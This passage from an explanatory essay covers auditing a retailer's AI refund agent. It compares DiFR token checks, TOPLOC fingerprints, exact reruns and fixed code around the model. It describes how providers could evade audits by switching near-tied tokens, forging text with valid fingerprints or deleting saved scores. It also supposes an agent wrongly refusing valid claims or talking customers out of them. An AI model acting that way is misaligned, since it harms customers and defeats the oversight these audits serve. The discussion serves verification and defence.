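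In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun, but these proofs are slow for language models. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one existing system would take about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and 18 days to check the proof.

Other methods tolerate rounding differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, rely on sampling with seeded noise, as in SGLang. A verifier feeds the recorded text back into its own copy of the model, adds the same noise to the tokens' scores and measures how far each recorded token fell short of the one it would have picked:

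gap = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The subscript v marks the verifier's choice and c the recorded token. If the totals are 21.40 for the verifier's choice and 21.38 for the recorded token, the gap of 0.02 is probably a rounding difference. A gap of 5 suggests that the provider used a different model, setting or seed. Because the verifier continues from the recorded text after a mismatch, one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

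In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the two smaller models, the method reliably detected a wrong seed or a model compressed to 4 bits per weight after 100 to 500 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a milder form of compression. On the third model, when the verifier had to allow for different GPUs, the standard score missed two subtler changes: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a fault that picked at random between the two most probable tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps improved detection.

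These results are good evidence that an auditor could catch a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model or ignores the agreed seeds. They are weaker evidence that an auditor could catch tampering with a single refund decision. If 2% of tokens differ for innocent reasons, a run of 2,000 tokens contains about 40 places where the provider could change a token and blame rounding. The provider could switch only between tokens whose totals were nearly tied, which greatly limits its choice, but one of those ties might be between paying the refund and refusing it.

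TOPLOC checks the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of tokens. Every 32 tokens, the provider records a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them less. A verifier recalculates the values and counts how many differ substantially. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 differences. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67. The method made no errors in their tests, which also covered different models and number formats, but they expect smaller changes to a prompt or model to be harder to detect.

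TOPLOC can't show that the model generated the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider could write any answer it liked, run the correct model over it to produce the fingerprints, and pass the check. The retailer's log could then contain a forged refund refusal with valid fingerprints.

| Method | What the auditor compares | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun, as in EigenAI | Every byte of the output | Errors that the original run and the rerun share |
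| DiFR's token check | Each token with the one that the same seed should give | A switch between nearly tied tokens |
| TOPLOC | The model's internal values | Text that the model did not choose |

Providers have more reason to be honest if they can't predict which runs an auditor will check. *TensorCommitments* (2026) makes this point about audits that examine only some of a model's layers. If the provider knows which layers the auditor will check, it can cheat in the others without being caught. The auditor should therefore randomly choose what to check after the provider has committed to its results.

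### Where reproducible randomness fails

Anyone who obtains the retailer's key can compute the secret part of every draw. If the draws use nothing else, that person can predict which claims will escape review. Kroll and colleagues cite an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that made the draws and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. Changing the key daily would limit the damage from a leak, and adding a beacon value published after a claim is filed would stop the thief from knowing the result before filing.

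A seed can't restore old data, so the auditor also needs the recorded inputs and tool results. The retailer should commit to these as well as to the key. Otherwise it could keep the genuine seed and change the policy text until the rerun produced a convenient answer.

The model itself may be harder to obtain. An exact rerun, DiFR and TOPLOC all require its weights, so if a company keeps them secret, its customers cannot use any of these methods without its help. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of the model, saves the scores behind each answer and gives the user a commitment to those scores. An auditor then sends queries that look like any other customer's, and the provider must supply cryptographic proofs about how it computed the replies. This tests whether the provider is generally honest without revealing the weights. But if the user has not asked for an audit within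 a set period, the provider may delete the saved scores, perhaps before anyone questions a particular refund.

If the provider has withdrawn the model, an auditor can use a published hash to confirm that an archived copy is the right one, but not to recover deleted weights. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that even with the weights, nobody can reconstruct how training produced them without the training data, code and other details. An auditor may therefore be able to reproduce a wrong refund but not find the flaw in training that led to it.

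Cost is a smaller obstacle. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 claims a month and each run uses 20,000 tokens. At $3 per million tokens, an auditor could recheck every run for about $600, or a random 5% for $30. TOPLOC's fingerprints for the whole month would take about 1.6 gigabytes. Exact reruns would also require slower serving for every run an auditor might want to repeat.

Reproducing an output does not always explain it. If a customer asks why staff reviewed claim 48213, "the draw was 0.18 and we review everything below 0.25" is a complete answer, because the rule gives everyone the same chance. But if the agent refused a valid claim, a similar answer about its seed would not show why the model gave refusal any probability at all, or whether a different delivery date would have changed its decision.

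### Fixed rules around a variable model

A related design extends the retailer's date check to other actions. The model's proposals can vary from run to run, but ordinary code decides whether to carry them out. The retailer's agent might propose a refund by submitting an order number and a reason. The code would look up the delivery date and price, calculate the amount, check for earlier refunds, and either pay the refund or block it.

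Some properties then hold whatever the model writes, regardless of the seed, the temperature or the provider's hardware. If the code is correct and is the only route to the payment system, the agent can't pay more than the purchase price or refund the same order twice. A developer might even test every case. Delivery dates up to ten years back, combined with yes-or-no answers to whether the goods are faulty and whether the retailer has already paid, give about 14,600 combinations, which a computer could run through in seconds.

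For larger programs, Kroll and colleagues recommend software verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input. They caution that the proof only shows that the program matches its specification, which may be incomplete, unlawful or unwise. If the specification limits each refund to $500 but doesn't limit the total per customer, the agent could pay one customer $900 in two $450 refunds on different orders.

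Timing can also break a rule that looks certain to hold. Suppose the retailer allows $10,000 of refunds a day and $300 remains. Two copies of the agent propose $300 refunds at the same moment. The code checks both before recording either, so both pass and the retailer exceeds its limit. To prevent this, the code has to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step.

The guarantee also depends on where the facts come from. The delivery date is in the order database, but the model infers the reason for the refund from an email. If the retailer accepts returns of faulty goods for a year and the model wrongly labels an unwanted kettle as faulty, the code will apply the rule correctly to the wrong label and approve a refund on day 45. The retailer could ask for a photograph or send such claims to staff, but somebody or something still has to judge whether the kettle is faulty.

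Code that only blocks actions does not catch wrong refusals. The retailer could have the code check refusals too, and send a claim to staff whenever the recorded facts show that the customer qualifies. This would catch a model that refuses an ordinary return on day 10, as long as the model passes on the order number. It would still miss a model that persuades the customer not to make a claim, or one that promises a replacement the retailer does not sell.

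For the part of the decision it covers, fixed code is much easier to audit than a model. The auditor needs only the program, the recorded facts and the model's proposal, and can rerun the check on an ordinary computer long after the provider has retired the model. If the retailer committed to a hash of the program beforehand, the auditor can also confirm that the program hasn't changed since.
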